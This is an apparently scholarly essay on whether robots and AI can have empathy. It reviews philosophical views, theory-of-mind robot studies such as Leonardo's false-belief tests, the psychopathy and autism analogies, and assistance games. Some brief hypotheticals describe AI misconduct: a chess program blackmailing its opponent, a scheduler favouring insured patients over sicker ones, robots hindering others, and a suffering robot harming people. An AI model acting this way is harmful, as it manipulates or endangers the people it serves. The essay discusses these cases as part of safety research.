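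Wales expects future social robots to seem to have an inner life without having one. He also reports an objection by the philosopher Paul Schweizer, who argues that whether a device computes anything depends on how people choose to interpret it. If so, calling a robot empathic might be like calling a stone a paperweight, which is true only because of how someone uses it. A functionalist can answer that the robot's alarm value has effects however people interpret it, since the robot stops going to find a nurse if engineers hold that value constant.

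The doctor is an easy case for a functionalist. She understands the patient and acts for his sake, so she has cognitive empathy and empathic concern but not a shared state. The con artist who posed as a bank's security officer is harder, because he follows his victim's fear as closely as the doctor follows her patient's. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) makes a similar observation about psychopathic patients, who can be very good at cognitive empathy while feeling no remorse. A functionalist therefore has to count motives among the states that matter and look at what someone does when kindness no longer benefits them, as when the con artist hangs up once he has the money.

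### Empathy as something felt

On the *experiential view*, a state that nobody feels is not empathy, whatever it does. Montemayor and colleagues quote Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, as saying that simulated intelligence may be intelligence, but simulated emotion cannot be emotion. Pain makes this persuasive, because a program could model a burn down to the last nerve ending without anyone being hurt. If affective empathy means sharing a feeling, a machine without feelings cannot have it. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when conversational AI seems to share someone's experience, its response is untruthful, however eloquent.

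The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, had already observed in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) that people respond well to artificial empathy until they learn it came from an AI. She offers two explanations. First, someone who knows that an AI produced the words can no longer feel that anyone is sharing her pain. Second, human empathy is tiring and limited, so a person who gives it shows the recipient that she matters, whereas an AI spends neither time nor emotion on her.

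Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy is still valuable even if the child doubts it is genuine. They also dispute the argument that empathy must take something from the giver to be genuine. In one study, people who learned to think of empathy as unlimited became more empathic. Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that anyone would find a hug less genuine because the giver thought of empathy this way.

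Their reply exposes a limit in Perry's argument, which concerns *perceived empathy*, meaning how empathic people judge a machine to be, whatever goes on inside it. A patient's disappointment on learning that a machine wrote a message doesn't show whether the machine felt anything. The argument that empathy takes time and emotional effort also applies less well to robots than to chatbots. A chatbot can comfort thousands of people at once, but the linen robot can be at only one bed at a time, so it has limited time to give someone, even if it bears no emotional burden.

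Montemayor and colleagues conclude that empathic AI is impossible, immoral or both, which seems to place them with Turkle and Perry, but they also write that the provider of empathy "needs no qualitative states", meaning she need not have any particular felt experience. Their main argument concerns attention. A patient may anxiously mention that his headache keeps coming back, then wait to see whether the doctor responds before he says more. A good doctor picks up the hint because her emotions and her desire to help him guide what she notices. In their view, an AI has no intention to help, so it can only "care" for someone by accident. They extend the argument to future machines that might be conscious.

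This is a good objection to a system that produces sympathetic sentences but has no aim concerning their reader. It is much weaker as a claim about every possible machine, because it assumes the point in dispute, that no machine could have goals that direct its attention towards someone's welfare. The paper also bases empathic attention on biological experience, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the giver need not feel anything in particular. Elsewhere, Halpern seems to lean towards the view that feeling matters. The Good Men Project quotes her as saying that the most clinically valuable empathy requires a doctor to "experience something" while listening.

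A strict experiential view reasonably holds that the tired doctor helped her patient well without empathising with him. De Vignemont and Singer note that doctors can learn to control their emotions to a high degree, and many would recognise doing the job properly while feeling numb. But if she could help him well without empathy, perhaps a machine could too.

Someone who holds the experiential view might answer that the doctor still differs from a machine. *Why care resists coding* says that current medical AI lacks first-person experience and answerability within the clinical relationship. The patient can ask the doctor next week why she seemed so distant, and she will owe him an answer. However, a hospital could make somebody answerable for a robot without giving the robot feelings. It seems more important that the doctor has felt fear and grief at other times and will again. But if past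 feeling is enough to make her empathic today, then her empathy depends partly on her history.

### Empathy as something with a history

The *authenticity* view holds that a state's origin matters as well as its features. Lim and Yalçin illustrate this with a theme-park castle. It may have all the right towers and parapets, but it would seem more authentic if skilled artisans had built it with techniques like those of 18th-century builders. By analogy, authentic empathy in a robot may depend both on having the essential features of empathy and on acquiring them in a similar way to people. Lim and Okuno had made the underlying argument in 2015.

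Lim and Yalçin begin with Damasio's claim that feeling involves the body, and they compare a low battery to hunger. They then ask what distinguishes a robot that has a low battery from one that feels bad about it. They think the robot should learn what its states mean through experience, as an infant does with its caregivers, because a table that pairs each bad state with a ready-made reaction would only copy the reactions.

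This view fits the common complaint that nobody can understand a feeling they haven't had. It also explains how the doctor can have empathy for her patient even on an evening when she feels numb. She probably noticed the glance at the door because she has spent years with frightened people and has been frightened herself. An actor who learned the same gestures for a training film could reproduce the scene exactly, but few people would credit him with empathy for the patient.

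Copying is a harder case. Lim and Yalçin observe that robots, unlike people, can build on one another's learning, for instance by starting from a saved version of a trained system. Suppose a robot spends two years on the ward with nurses who correct and reassure it, and engineers then copy everything it has learned into a new robot of the same design. The new robot would respond to the man in bed four exactly as the first would.

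If only the older robot has empathy, that empathy makes no difference to what either robot does. If the new one has it too, then a robot can borrow another's history, and engineers could presumably have written in the same values directly. History may therefore be better understood as evidence of empathy. A robot that learned about distress over two years of varied situations is less likely to be running a short list of reactions, much as a castle's building records help to show that its walls are solid stone rather than painted plaster.

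Lim and Yalçin also tend to write about whether people would *perceive* a robot's empathy as authentic. A robot with a life story may well impress people more, but that claim is also about perceived empathy. If a robot's empathy did require real distress to be authentic, building such a robot would mean creating something that could suffer. Lim and Yalçin call this morally fraught, and warn that a robot driven to reduce its own pain might try to eliminate the source, which could be the people who came to it for comfort.

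### A matter of degree

Some researchers avoid asking whether a machine's empathy is real. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) considers which capabilities each use of AI requires. An assistant that helps with practical care may need fewer than a system for mental health therapy, where it matters that patients feel truly cared for. *In praise of empathic AI* uses the phrase "expressions of empathy", which leaves open what produces them. That phrase is adequate for studying how people react, but not for deciding what a robot has become, because the con artist's phone calls also contain expressions of empathy.

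There is evidence that people can have one of the capacities behind empathy and lack another. Psychopathic people can read emotions that they don't share. Malinowska cites research that found roughly the opposite pattern in people with Asperger's syndrome, who had difficulty recognising emotions but whose affective empathy was similar to other people's. De Waal and Preston emphasise that emotional and cognitive empathy remain connected in evolution and in the brain. That connection applies to mammals, however, and an engineer can build one capacity into a machine without the others.

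*Something like empathy*, in a robot, is therefore best understood as a set of capacities, each of which the robot can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- It represents what a person sees, believes, wants or feels, and gets this right for people and situations that are new to it.
- The person's condition changes an internal state of the robot's own, and that state affects much of what the robot does.
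- It keeps track of whose condition it is responding to.
- It acts to improve the person's condition even when nobody rewards it for this and it has an easier way to quiet its own alarm.

A robot could understand people in fine detail and never act for their sake. Another could help people reliably without sharing their emotional state, as a tired doctor might. Perceived empathy is not one of these capacities, because people may see empathy in a robot that has none of them. Two robots with the same capacities have something like empathy to the same degree, even if only one of them feels anything.

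## Can a robot learn what a person sees, believes and wants?

To help someone, a robot has to infer what she knows and wants from what it can observe, such as where her head is pointing and what her hands are doing. In 2002 the roboticist Brian Scassellati published a plan for building this ability into a humanoid robot in stages. He took the stages from two theories of child development, by the psychologists Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen. In Baron-Cohen's theory, infants first notice when something moves as if it had a goal, and where eyes are pointing. Later they notice when they and another person are attending to the same thing, and eventually they understand that people have beliefs.

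Scassellati began with the early stages. His software found faces and eyes in the camera image, tracked moving objects and compared their paths with a few simple physical rules. A rolling ball that slows down fits these rules, but an object that starts moving by itself does not, so the software would class that object as animate. The robot attributed attention and intentions only to animate things. It judged attention from the direction of the head and intentions from how a thing moved in relation to other objects. Scassellati also suggested that building both theories into a robot could help psychologists compare them.

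With these skills, a robot can tell what a person is looking at now, but not what she still believes about something that changed after she looked away.

### The false-belief task

Psychologists test for an understanding of belief with the *false-belief task*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a toy in one of two containers and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the toy to the other container. Sally comes back, and the researcher asks a child where Sally will look for it. Children typically begin to answer correctly at around age four, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Social Cognition Overview*. Younger children tend to point to where the toy really is.

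Because Anne moves the toy, a child cannot answer correctly just by pointing to it. But a child or robot could still pass by following the rule "people look where they last put things", without representing any belief. Passing one version of the task therefore proves little. Researchers need versions in which following such a rule gives a different answer from keeping track of what each person saw.

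### How Leonardo kept track of other people's beliefs

In their 2009 paper on mindreading, Breazeal and colleagues turned the task into a live test for Leonardo, their expressive humanoid robot. Leonardo watched someone trying to get a snack out of a locked box, and the researchers recorded what it did to help instead of asking it a question.

The robot's design, called *self-as-simulator*, has it infer another's mental state by running its own perception and planning from the other's position. The idea comes from *simulation theory*, which holds that people understand others by using their own minds as if they were in the other person's place. According to the MIT Media Lab, this appeals to designers because the robot can reuse the machinery it already has instead of needing a separate system for modelling people.

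The reuse begins with perception. Leonardo's software keeps a record for every object it detects, with the object's position, colour and other properties and how these have changed over time. The researchers call these records the robot's beliefs. For each person nearby, the software keeps a second set, which it builds from a filtered copy of the robot's own observations:

O′ = { P(o) : o is in O, and V(o) = 1 }

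O is everything the robot's sensors report at that moment. V(o) is 1 if the person can see the thing reported and 0 if not. The software counts a thing as visible if it lies inside a cone extending from the person's head and nothing the robot has detected blocks the view. P converts positions relative to the robot into positions relative to the person. The same software that maintains the robot's own records then processes the observations that remain, O′.

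The second set of records preserves what the person saw earlier. Labelling each object as visible or not visible to the person would be simpler, but a label would describe only the present moment. Suppose a man watches someone put chips in the left box and cookies in the right one, then goes out. While he is away, someone swaps the snacks and closes the lids. The software updates the robot's own records but not the man's, because V is 0 for everything that happens in his absence. When he comes back, he can see that the boxes are closed but not what is inside, so the software adds only the closed lids to his records. They still place the chips on the left, a false belief that results from the missed update and that no programmer wrote in.

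The robot then works out what he wants. It plans its own actions with *schemas*, each of which links an action to the conditions it requires and the result it should produce. Opening a box requires an unlocked lock, and taking out a snack requires an open box. When the robot plans an action, it starts from a goal and works back through these conditions. It infers a person's goal by working forward from his movement. It compares his arm movement with its own movements, finds a schema that uses a similar one on an object near his hand, and checks what that action would make possible. If he is reaching for a lock within 20 centimetres of the hasp on the left box, he is probably unlocking that box, so he probably wants what is inside. The robot looks up the contents in *his* records, which list chips. The search stops when more than one next step is possible.

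Finally, the robot looks up the chips in its *own* records, finds them in the right box, and uses that location to plan its help. *Toward Helpful Robot Teammates* (Gray and Breazeal, 2005) described an earlier version that used the same structure to deal with failure. When a person's action failed, the robot repeated it for him or looked for a condition he had not met.

Leonardo's hands were too clumsy to pass anyone a packet, so the researchers gave it a control panel that opened either of two small boxes near the person, one with chips and one with cookies. In one test, two people watched the experimenters load the larger boxes, but only one of them was there when the contents were swapped. Each later came in alone and reached for the same large box. The person who had missed the swap wanted the chips he thought were still inside, and Leonardo opened the small box of chips for him. The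 other person knew the large box now held cookies and wanted those, and Leonardo opened the small box of cookies. An object model would have had no basis for treating the two differently, since both made the same movement towards the same box. A rule about where people last put things would not have helped either.

When the researchers took the control panel away, Leonardo pointed the first person to the correct box and did nothing for the second, who needed no help. In another version, the chips were no longer in the box where the person had last seen them, but in a second box whose key lay in plain view. The person began opening a third box, which held only the key to the first box, and Leonardo pointed to the key to the second.

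Twenty people did the same tasks and were told not to speak. Depending on the task, 13 to 16 of them handed over the right snack, and several others helped by pointing. In the basic swap, three people handed over the wrong one. Some said they had trouble remembering where the snacks were and who knew what. Leonardo produced a suitable response every time, but this doesn't mean it understands minds better than people do. Its software can store the locations of two packets without forgetting them, and the paper lists one outcome for each task and condition instead of a success rate over repeated runs.

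### Learning from a teacher with a different view

Breazeal and colleagues also tested whether the second set of records would help the robot learn. In one task, a teacher sat across the table from the learner and put pegs into blocks with holes. A barrier hid a blue block from the teacher but not from the learner, and that block's hole stayed empty. The learner might conclude that the rule is "fill every block except the blue one" if she considers only what she can see, or "fill every block" if she considers what the teacher could see.

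The researchers first gave this task and three others to 41 people. Twenty watched a live teacher, and 21 saw still images of the finished arrangements without the teacher. In the second task, the teacher put beads only on certain blocks in the half of the table that seemed to be hers. The last two tasks tested whether people would rotate a figure so that it looked the same to them as it had to the teacher.

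| Task | Group | Rule that takes the teacher's perspective | Rule that does not | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filling holes | Teacher present | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| | Images only | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| 2. Marking blocks | Teacher present | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| | Images only | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| 3. Copying a row of buildings | Teacher present | 60% | 40% | – |
| | Images only | 0% | 100% | – |
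| 4. Copying a word | Teacher present | 70% | 30% | – |
| | Images only | 0% | 100% | – |

People were much more likely to take the teacher's perspective when there was a teacher. However, those with a teacher answered by applying the rule to a new set of real blocks, while those without one picked the best match from a set of images. Some of the difference may therefore come from how people answered, or from having watched the actions in order.

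The robot ran its learning software twice on each demonstration, once on its own records and once on the teacher's. The teacher's records of the first task contain no blue block, so the rule "fill every block" fits both demonstrations perfectly. When the two results differed, the robot adopted the one from the teacher's records. The researchers then repeated the tasks with perspective-taking turned off. This kind of test, called an *ablation*, shows which behaviour depends on the component removed. With perspective-taking on, the robot favoured the most common rule among people who had a teacher, but with it off, the robot favoured the most common rule among people who saw only images.

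The match is impressive because the researchers built the software before they ran the human study, so they could not have adjusted it to fit. The match is weakest on the first task, where 65 per cent of the people with a teacher fitted neither rule and only six out of 20 chose the most common rule. Many of the others thought of rules about number or spatial arrangement, which the robot could not represent.

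Leonardo also had a good deal of help. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the snacks, the boxes, and the headbands and gloves that people wore, to within about a millimetre. The physical robot could not handle pegs, so a simulated copy did the learning tasks while the teacher moved virtual blocks with a mouse. The researchers wrote the schemas for locks, boxes and snacks by hand. The software settled on a single explanation of what a person was doing, and Breazeal and colleagues acknowledged that more complex settings would require several, each with a probability. Leonardo could therefore work out what a particular person believed about a few familiar objects, but it did not have to learn that people have beliefs, because its designers had built this in.

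### Learning from examples

Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, tried building in much less knowledge. At Columbia University, they filmed a small robot from above in a playpen with green circles that stood for food. A neural network received a 64-by-64-pixel image and had to produce another showing how the scene would end, with the robot's path as a dark smear and any eaten circle gone. The researchers gave the network no information identifying the robot or indicating that the green pixels mattered.

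Across four kinds of behaviour, the network predicted a path that came within one robot's width of the right place in 98.5 per cent of test cases. The researchers left out 6.65 per cent of cases because their scoring software could not reliably find the path or the food. For three of the four behaviours, the input image also showed the first half of the path. When the image showed only the starting position, the network often drew a blur, which is a reasonable output when several paths are possible.

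Another experiment tested whether the network could account for the robot's perspective. The robot always drove to the nearest circle it could "see", and a red box sometimes hid a circle from it, though never from the overhead camera. The researchers first trained the network only on cases in which the nearest circle was visible to the robot. It then predicted new cases of that kind with 97.3 per cent accuracy, but cases in which the nearest circle was hidden with only 56.82 per cent. After they changed the training set so that half the cases had a hidden circle, accuracy on hidden cases rose to 100 per cent. The network learned from examples how the robot behaved when a box was in the way, rather than inferring unaided that the robot's view differed from the camera's.

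The robot in the playpen lacked information about one circle but held no false belief, although Chen and colleagues call this a false-belief test. In place of real vision, a program drew a straight line from the robot to each circle and checked whether the box crossed it. Since the robot also drove in straight lines, a network that had learned that the robot doesn't drive through red boxes would make the same predictions as one that had learned that it can't see through them. The researchers showed that moving the box changed the network's prediction, but this fits both explanations. They concede that no experiment can prove whether an observer fully models another agent or only appears to.

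The university's press release, *Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot* (Evarts, 2021), went further. It quotes Chen as saying that the observer could tell "without being guided" whether its partner could see the circle, and that this was "perhaps a primitive form of empathy". The drop to 56.82 per cent contradicts the first claim. The second is true at most in a very weak sense of cognitive empathy, because the network predicted its partner's path but had no feelings about it and no aim concerning the partner.

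A group at MIT worked on wants instead of sight. In an article from the same year, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes simulated robots that move around a grid with physical goals, such as reaching a tree, and social goals, such as helping another robot water it. A level 0 robot has only physical goals. A level 1 robot can also help or hinder other robots, but assumes they have only physical goals. A level 2 robot assumes the others may have social goals too, so it can join one robot in helping another.

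A robot at level 1 or 2 watches its companion and estimates the companion's goal. It then multiplies the companion's estimated reward by a weight and adds the result to its own reward to help, or subtracts it to hinder. With a weight of one half, if the robot expects its companion to gain 10 points from reaching the tree, a helper gains 5 points when the companion gets there and a hinderer loses 5. The planner itself finds a way to help or hinder, for instance by moving an obstacle. Twelve people watched 196 clips of these robots, and their judgments of which were helping and which were hindering mostly matched the model's.

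Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, extended the method to cooperation, conflict, coercion, competition and exchange. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical description of choosing actions step by step to earn reward.) Their robot could carry out these interactions in new settings without having seen an example of any of them. Unlike the Columbia network, which needed examples of hidden food before it could predict what would happen, the MIT robots could do without examples because their designers, like Leonardo's, had supplied the structure, in this case a formula for what it means to help.

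### Robots that use language models

More recent systems get much of that structure from language models, whose training text contains many examples of people looking for things in the wrong place. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds. But a model can read in a written story that someone left the room, while a robot has to notice it.

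*MindPower* (2025) gives a vision-language model the role of a household robot and shows it a video of people acting and talking. The model must first describe what happened, then state what the person believes and what is actually true. It then gives a desire, an intention and a decision, followed by a list of actions such as opening a cupboard, picking up a cup and giving it to someone. The stated belief is easier to read and check than the internal numbers of a network that turns images straight into movements. A researcher could also edit that belief, so that the person now knows where the cup is, and see whether the list of actions changes.

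The model infers what the person believes and probably wants, but whoever wrote the prompt chose what the robot wants. The instructions require the line about the robot's desire to express the desire "to help the current human" every time.

*MindHelper* (2026) addresses when a robot should step in. A simulated humanoid watches a man called David, who is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing at first, but once the mistake stops David from finding the apple, it fetches the apple from the refrigerator and gives it to him. The situation closely resembles Leonardo's swapped snacks, except that the robot also has to judge whether the false belief matters. It needs to do this because people hold many harmless false beliefs and would find it unbearable to have a robot correct them all.

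*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) offers a remedy for Leonardo's tendency to settle on one explanation. A person and a robot build something together while looking at it from different sides, and the robot does not know what the finished structure should look like from the person's side. For each possible target, a language model generates the actions a person would plausibly take. The system compares these with what the person has done and updates the probability of each target.

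Suppose the target is either a wall or a tower, and the robot starts by giving each a probability of 50 per cent. The person puts a second block beside the first. If the model rates that move at 0.8 for someone building a wall and 0.2 for someone building a tower, the probability of a wall rises to 80 per cent. A second move with the same ratings raises it to about 94 per cent. If the person then removes a block, the probability of a wall can fall. The planner and a component that handles conversation both receive these probabilities, which the person's replies also change.

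*Belief-Aware VLM Model for Human-like Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that stores earlier scenes as lists of numbers instead of writing beliefs down. To answer a question about a video, the model retrieves the most similar scenes and uses them in place of a belief. Its tests include HD-EPIC, a collection of kitchen recordings from cameras worn by the cooks. Because these cameras recorded roughly what the cooks saw, a memory of the video is a fair approximation of the cook's own memory. This would not be true for a robot standing across the kitchen, which could record someone moving the salt behind the cook's back. Without something like Leonardo's filter, the robot could easily assume the cook knew the salt had been moved.

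### What each theory tells a designer to build

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people understand one another, and their theories lead to different robot designs. Chen and colleagues dismiss the main theories as too high-level and too human-centred to apply directly to robotics. The robot Leonardo is a counterexample, because its designers took its basic structure from simulation theory.

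The main advantage of simulation is that it needs little extra software. Leonardo's filter is short, and the robot needed the rest of the software anyway. The robot's records and the person's are also in the same format, so it can compare them directly and spot what the person has missed. But the method works only as far as the person resembles the robot. In the 2005 version, as Gray and Breazeal explain, the robot could recognise an action only if it had a matching movement of its own. Changing the viewpoint changes nothing else about the simulator, so a robot that can reach a high shelf might wrongly conclude that a wheelchair user who ignores the biscuits on it does not want any.

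*Theory theory* holds that people understand one another through general knowledge about how minds work, much as they know that unsupported things fall. For example, they know that someone who wants biscuits will usually go where she thinks they are, unless she can't reach them or is embarrassed to take more. A designer who follows this view gives the robot such knowledge and lets it draw conclusions. Engineers could never write down enough of this knowledge by hand, but language models can draw on training text that describes many kinds of people, including many who are nothing like a robot. This should help a robot understand the wheelchair users and children in some of the scenarios in *MindHelper*. The risk is that the robot treats an individual as a typical case, for example by assuming that a woman who opens the refrigerator at midnight is hungry, when she may be looking for her insulin.

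The philosopher Shaun Gallagher rejects an assumption both theories share, that other minds are hidden and must be inferred from a distance. According to his *interaction theory*, people mostly understand one another by interacting. They see impatience in a gesture and respond to it, and they make inferences only when something puzzles them. The false-belief task therefore measures an unusual skill, understanding someone they are only watching. A designer who accepts this would focus on timing, gaze, turn-taking and noticing quickly when a response has gone wrong. Leonardo had some of these abilities. It followed a person's gaze to an object, then looked back to check where the person was looking.

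Gallagher's view is a useful corrective to research in which a robot watches a video and answers questions about it, but it is less helpful with the swapped snacks. The two people who reached for the same box made the same movement, so the robot couldn't tell from the movement which of them was mistaken. It needed a record of what each had seen some minutes earlier. An interaction theorist could reply that the robot might simply have asked, "Are you after the chips?" Present-day robots can talk, and asking would often be quicker and more reliable than guessing from a hand near a lock. But the robot would still have to know who had been out of the room to tell that one of them needed asking.

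## Can a robot understand people and still not care about them?

Leonardo helped people get their snacks because its designers had given it the goal of helping. MIT's simulated robots could use the same estimate of a companion's goal either to help or to hinder. A robot can therefore work out what someone wants and then help, obstruct or ignore them, depending on its own goal.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, warn against building this kind of understanding without feeling. Damasio is one of the ten authors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

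1. Research on artificial empathy has built machines that recognise feelings and perform suitable responses, but it has overlooked affect, the feeling itself.
2. People who recognise others' feelings without sharing them can be dangerous.
3. Machines with the same combination would behave in similar ways.
4. Current research therefore promotes "sociopathic" machines, and preventing them requires machines with full empathy.

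The article also proposes making such machines vulnerable, so that they have something of their own to lose.

This description broadly fits current research. The robot Leonardo tracked what people believed, but no state in its software worsened when someone didn't get his chips. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave standard psychological tests to several language models. The large models scored higher than people, including psychology students, on cognitive empathy, but all the models scored lower than people on affective empathy. The low scores are harder to interpret because tests of affective empathy usually ask people to report their own feelings, and it is unclear what a language model's answers measure.

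### What research on psychopathy shows

Psychologists who study this combination in people usually call it *psychopathy*. They measure it with Robert Hare's checklist of 20 traits, which includes emotional traits, such as shallow affect and a lack of remorse, and behavioral ones, such as impulsivity and juvenile delinquency. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination".

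On the usual account, psychopathic people know what others feel but do not share it. Researchers disagree about how well psychopathic people understand others' feelings. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two recent meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* cites other meta-analytic evidence that psychopathic people's explicit understanding of distress is intact. Both findings could be right if psychopathic people can usually identify a feeling when asked but often fail to notice it unprompted.

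An experiment on shared feeling found a similar split. Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched films of hands touching, sometimes painfully. The participants also felt similar touches themselves so that the researchers could identify the brain regions involved. When the offenders simply watched the films, these regions responded less than in the comparison group. When the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the films, the gap shrank markedly. The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* quotes Christian Keysers, who worked on the study, comparing the offenders' empathy to a switch that seems to be off by default. But nobody knows whether they ever turn it on spontaneously in daily life, according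 to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013).

A larger study from the same year suggests the opposite. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 male prisoners pictures of everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and asked them to imagine each one happening to themselves or to someone else. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores had typical brain responses when they imagined their own pain but atypical responses when they imagined someone else's. Across all the prisoners, higher scores on the checklist's interpersonal and emotional traits went with weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion.

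The different instructions may explain part of this conflict. A person can coolly imagine a door closing on someone else's finger, but Meffert and colleagues asked their participants to feel with the person they saw. Neither experiment tested whether participants would have helped.

If Meffert's result holds up, being able to share other people's feelings is not enough to make someone care about them, because a person may not use that ability. Engineers would build the same problem into the hospital linen robot if they had its planner check its alarm only on request.

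Burghart and colleagues offer a different reason why psychopathic people might not share feelings. They gave questionnaires to 315 people from the general public and 50 patients in a secure hospital. In both groups, people with more psychopathic traits tended to have more trouble identifying and describing their own emotions, and this trouble statistically accounted for part of their lower empathy. The finding fits the view of Christov-Moore and colleagues, who want machines to have states of their own before they respond to other people's. But the researchers collected all the answers at one time, so the data cannot show which trait causes which. In addition, the hospital patients reported more psychopathic traits than the public but not significantly less empathy.

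Even in people, a lack of empathy predicts harm less well than the argument suggests. In 2014 David Vachon and colleagues combined 106 results on empathy and aggression in adults and found a correlation of −0.11, which means that differences in empathy accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. Many of these results came from questionnaires, which may understate the link. But psychopathic people are probably dangerous partly because of the other traits on Hare's list, such as impulsivity and manipulativeness.

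### Why a machine is a different case

Nerantzi defends a limited version of the comparison. In her view, psychopathic people and AI agents both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, but can still find effective ways to achieve their goals. She means people who are callous but controlled and may do well in business. However, psychopathic people are conscious and could in principle have the emotions they lack, whereas nobody has shown that any AI system is conscious. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) similarly argues, about language models, that psychopathy shows a brain can represent feelings accurately while its emotional responses are blunted, but doesn't show what happens in a system that never had any emotional machinery.

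Nerantzi also describes both as rationally self-interested, which fits machines poorly. By her own account, an AI agent chooses actions to reach goals that someone else has set, and cannot reconsider those goals. The con artist who posed as a bank's security officer wanted his victim's money. The linen robot has no such goal unless its designers add one, which they don't do merely by leaving out compassion.

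But a machine can do harm without any such motive. Nerantzi borrows the example of a chess program that blackmails its opponent because its only goal is to win. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable imagines a program that schedules operations and moves well-insured patients ahead of sicker ones. Crable adds that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to themselves, while a machine has no such fear. These examples support a narrower conclusion than Christov-Moore and colleagues draw, which is that a capable machine is dangerous if its goal doesn't include people's welfare. Shared feeling might be one way to include it, but the comparison with psychopathy doesn't show that it is the only way.

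### The comparison with autistic people

Roboticists had earlier made a different comparison, with autism. Breazeal wrote in 2005 that "highly functioning autistics" seem to "understand the emotions of others like a computer", by memorising and following rules. She cited a 1995 book by Baron-Cohen, whose theory of child development also guided Scassellati's robot. The comparison helps to explain the 2004 complaint that robots deal with us, at best, as socially impaired people would. In *Socially Impaired Robots*, a paper presented at a 2014 conference, Vitale, Williams and Johnston (2016) survey autism, psychopathy and schizophrenia to find out what social robots need. They conclude that a robot needs emotional and social intelligence together, and should understand people by simulating them.

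Grouping autism with psychopathy hides a large difference between them. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys, boys with other conduct problems and a comparison group. The boys with psychopathic tendencies understood other people's thoughts about as well as the comparison group did, but reported less empathy for victims of aggression. The autistic boys found it harder to work out what others thought, but cared about victims as much as the comparison group did. A robot that recognises distress but is indifferent to it is therefore not much like an autistic person, who may miss a hint but be very upset to learn that someone was hurt.

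Brain responses do not separate the two conditions as clearly. In a reply to other researchers, Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) discuss evidence that autistic people's responses to what others feel can also be abnormal when they only watch, and relatively normal when they are told to share the feeling. If people who care about victims and people who do not can show the same pattern, it is not a good measure of caring.

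Many researchers and autistic people now also reject the assumption that misunderstanding arises only on the autistic side. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, described a *double empathy problem*, in which two people who experience the world very differently each have trouble understanding the other. When one of them is autistic, only that person gets a diagnosis for it. For example, an autistic woman may look away to concentrate on a conversation, and the man she is talking to may misread this as boredom.

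Some experiments support this. In 2016 Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to events such as a joke or a compliment. Non-autistic viewers then tried to identify the event from each reaction, and were less accurate when the person was autistic. The following year, Noah Sasson and colleagues found that people formed worse first impressions of autistic adults from brief recordings, but not from transcripts of what they had said.

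Milton's idea also implies that autistic people should understand one another well. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 by having people pass a story along chains of eight, though they used only nine chains. Chains of only autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In 2025 Crompton and a larger team repeated the test with 311 people and found no difference between the three kinds of chain, although participants still tended to prefer dealing with people like themselves.

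The larger study counts against the claim that information gets lost when autistic and non-autistic people talk. It does not support the older view either, because the autistic chains did as well as the others. Lucy Livingston and colleagues object that researchers define the double empathy problem so loosely that it is hard to say which results would refute it. There is better evidence that non-autistic people often misread autistic people than that autistic people have a special understanding of one another.

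### Concern as a goal

Christov-Moore and colleagues claim that machines need affect to avoid becoming sociopathic. Someone could reply that the right goal is enough. The tired doctor felt nothing the day she fetched her patient's wife, but she was trying to help him. The robot Leonardo had a simple goal of this kind, limited to a few objects and boxes.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley worked out a more general version, now known as an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in turn or together, and both try to maximise the same quantity:

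E [ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, hₜ is what the person does and rₜ is what the robot does. R is the reward for that combination, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E means the expected value. The symbol θ stands for the person's preferences. The robot's only goal is to satisfy those preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to estimate them from what she does.

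Suppose the linen robot is playing such a game with the frightened man in bed four. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that he would like a nurse and a 40 per cent chance that he wants to be left alone. A visit from a nurse adds 10 points if he wants one and subtracts 10 if he does not. Asking him subtracts 1 point, because it disturbs him a little.

| The robot's choice | If he wants a nurse | If he wants to be alone | Expected value |
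|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a nurse | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Carry on with the linen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as he says | 9 | −1 | 5 |

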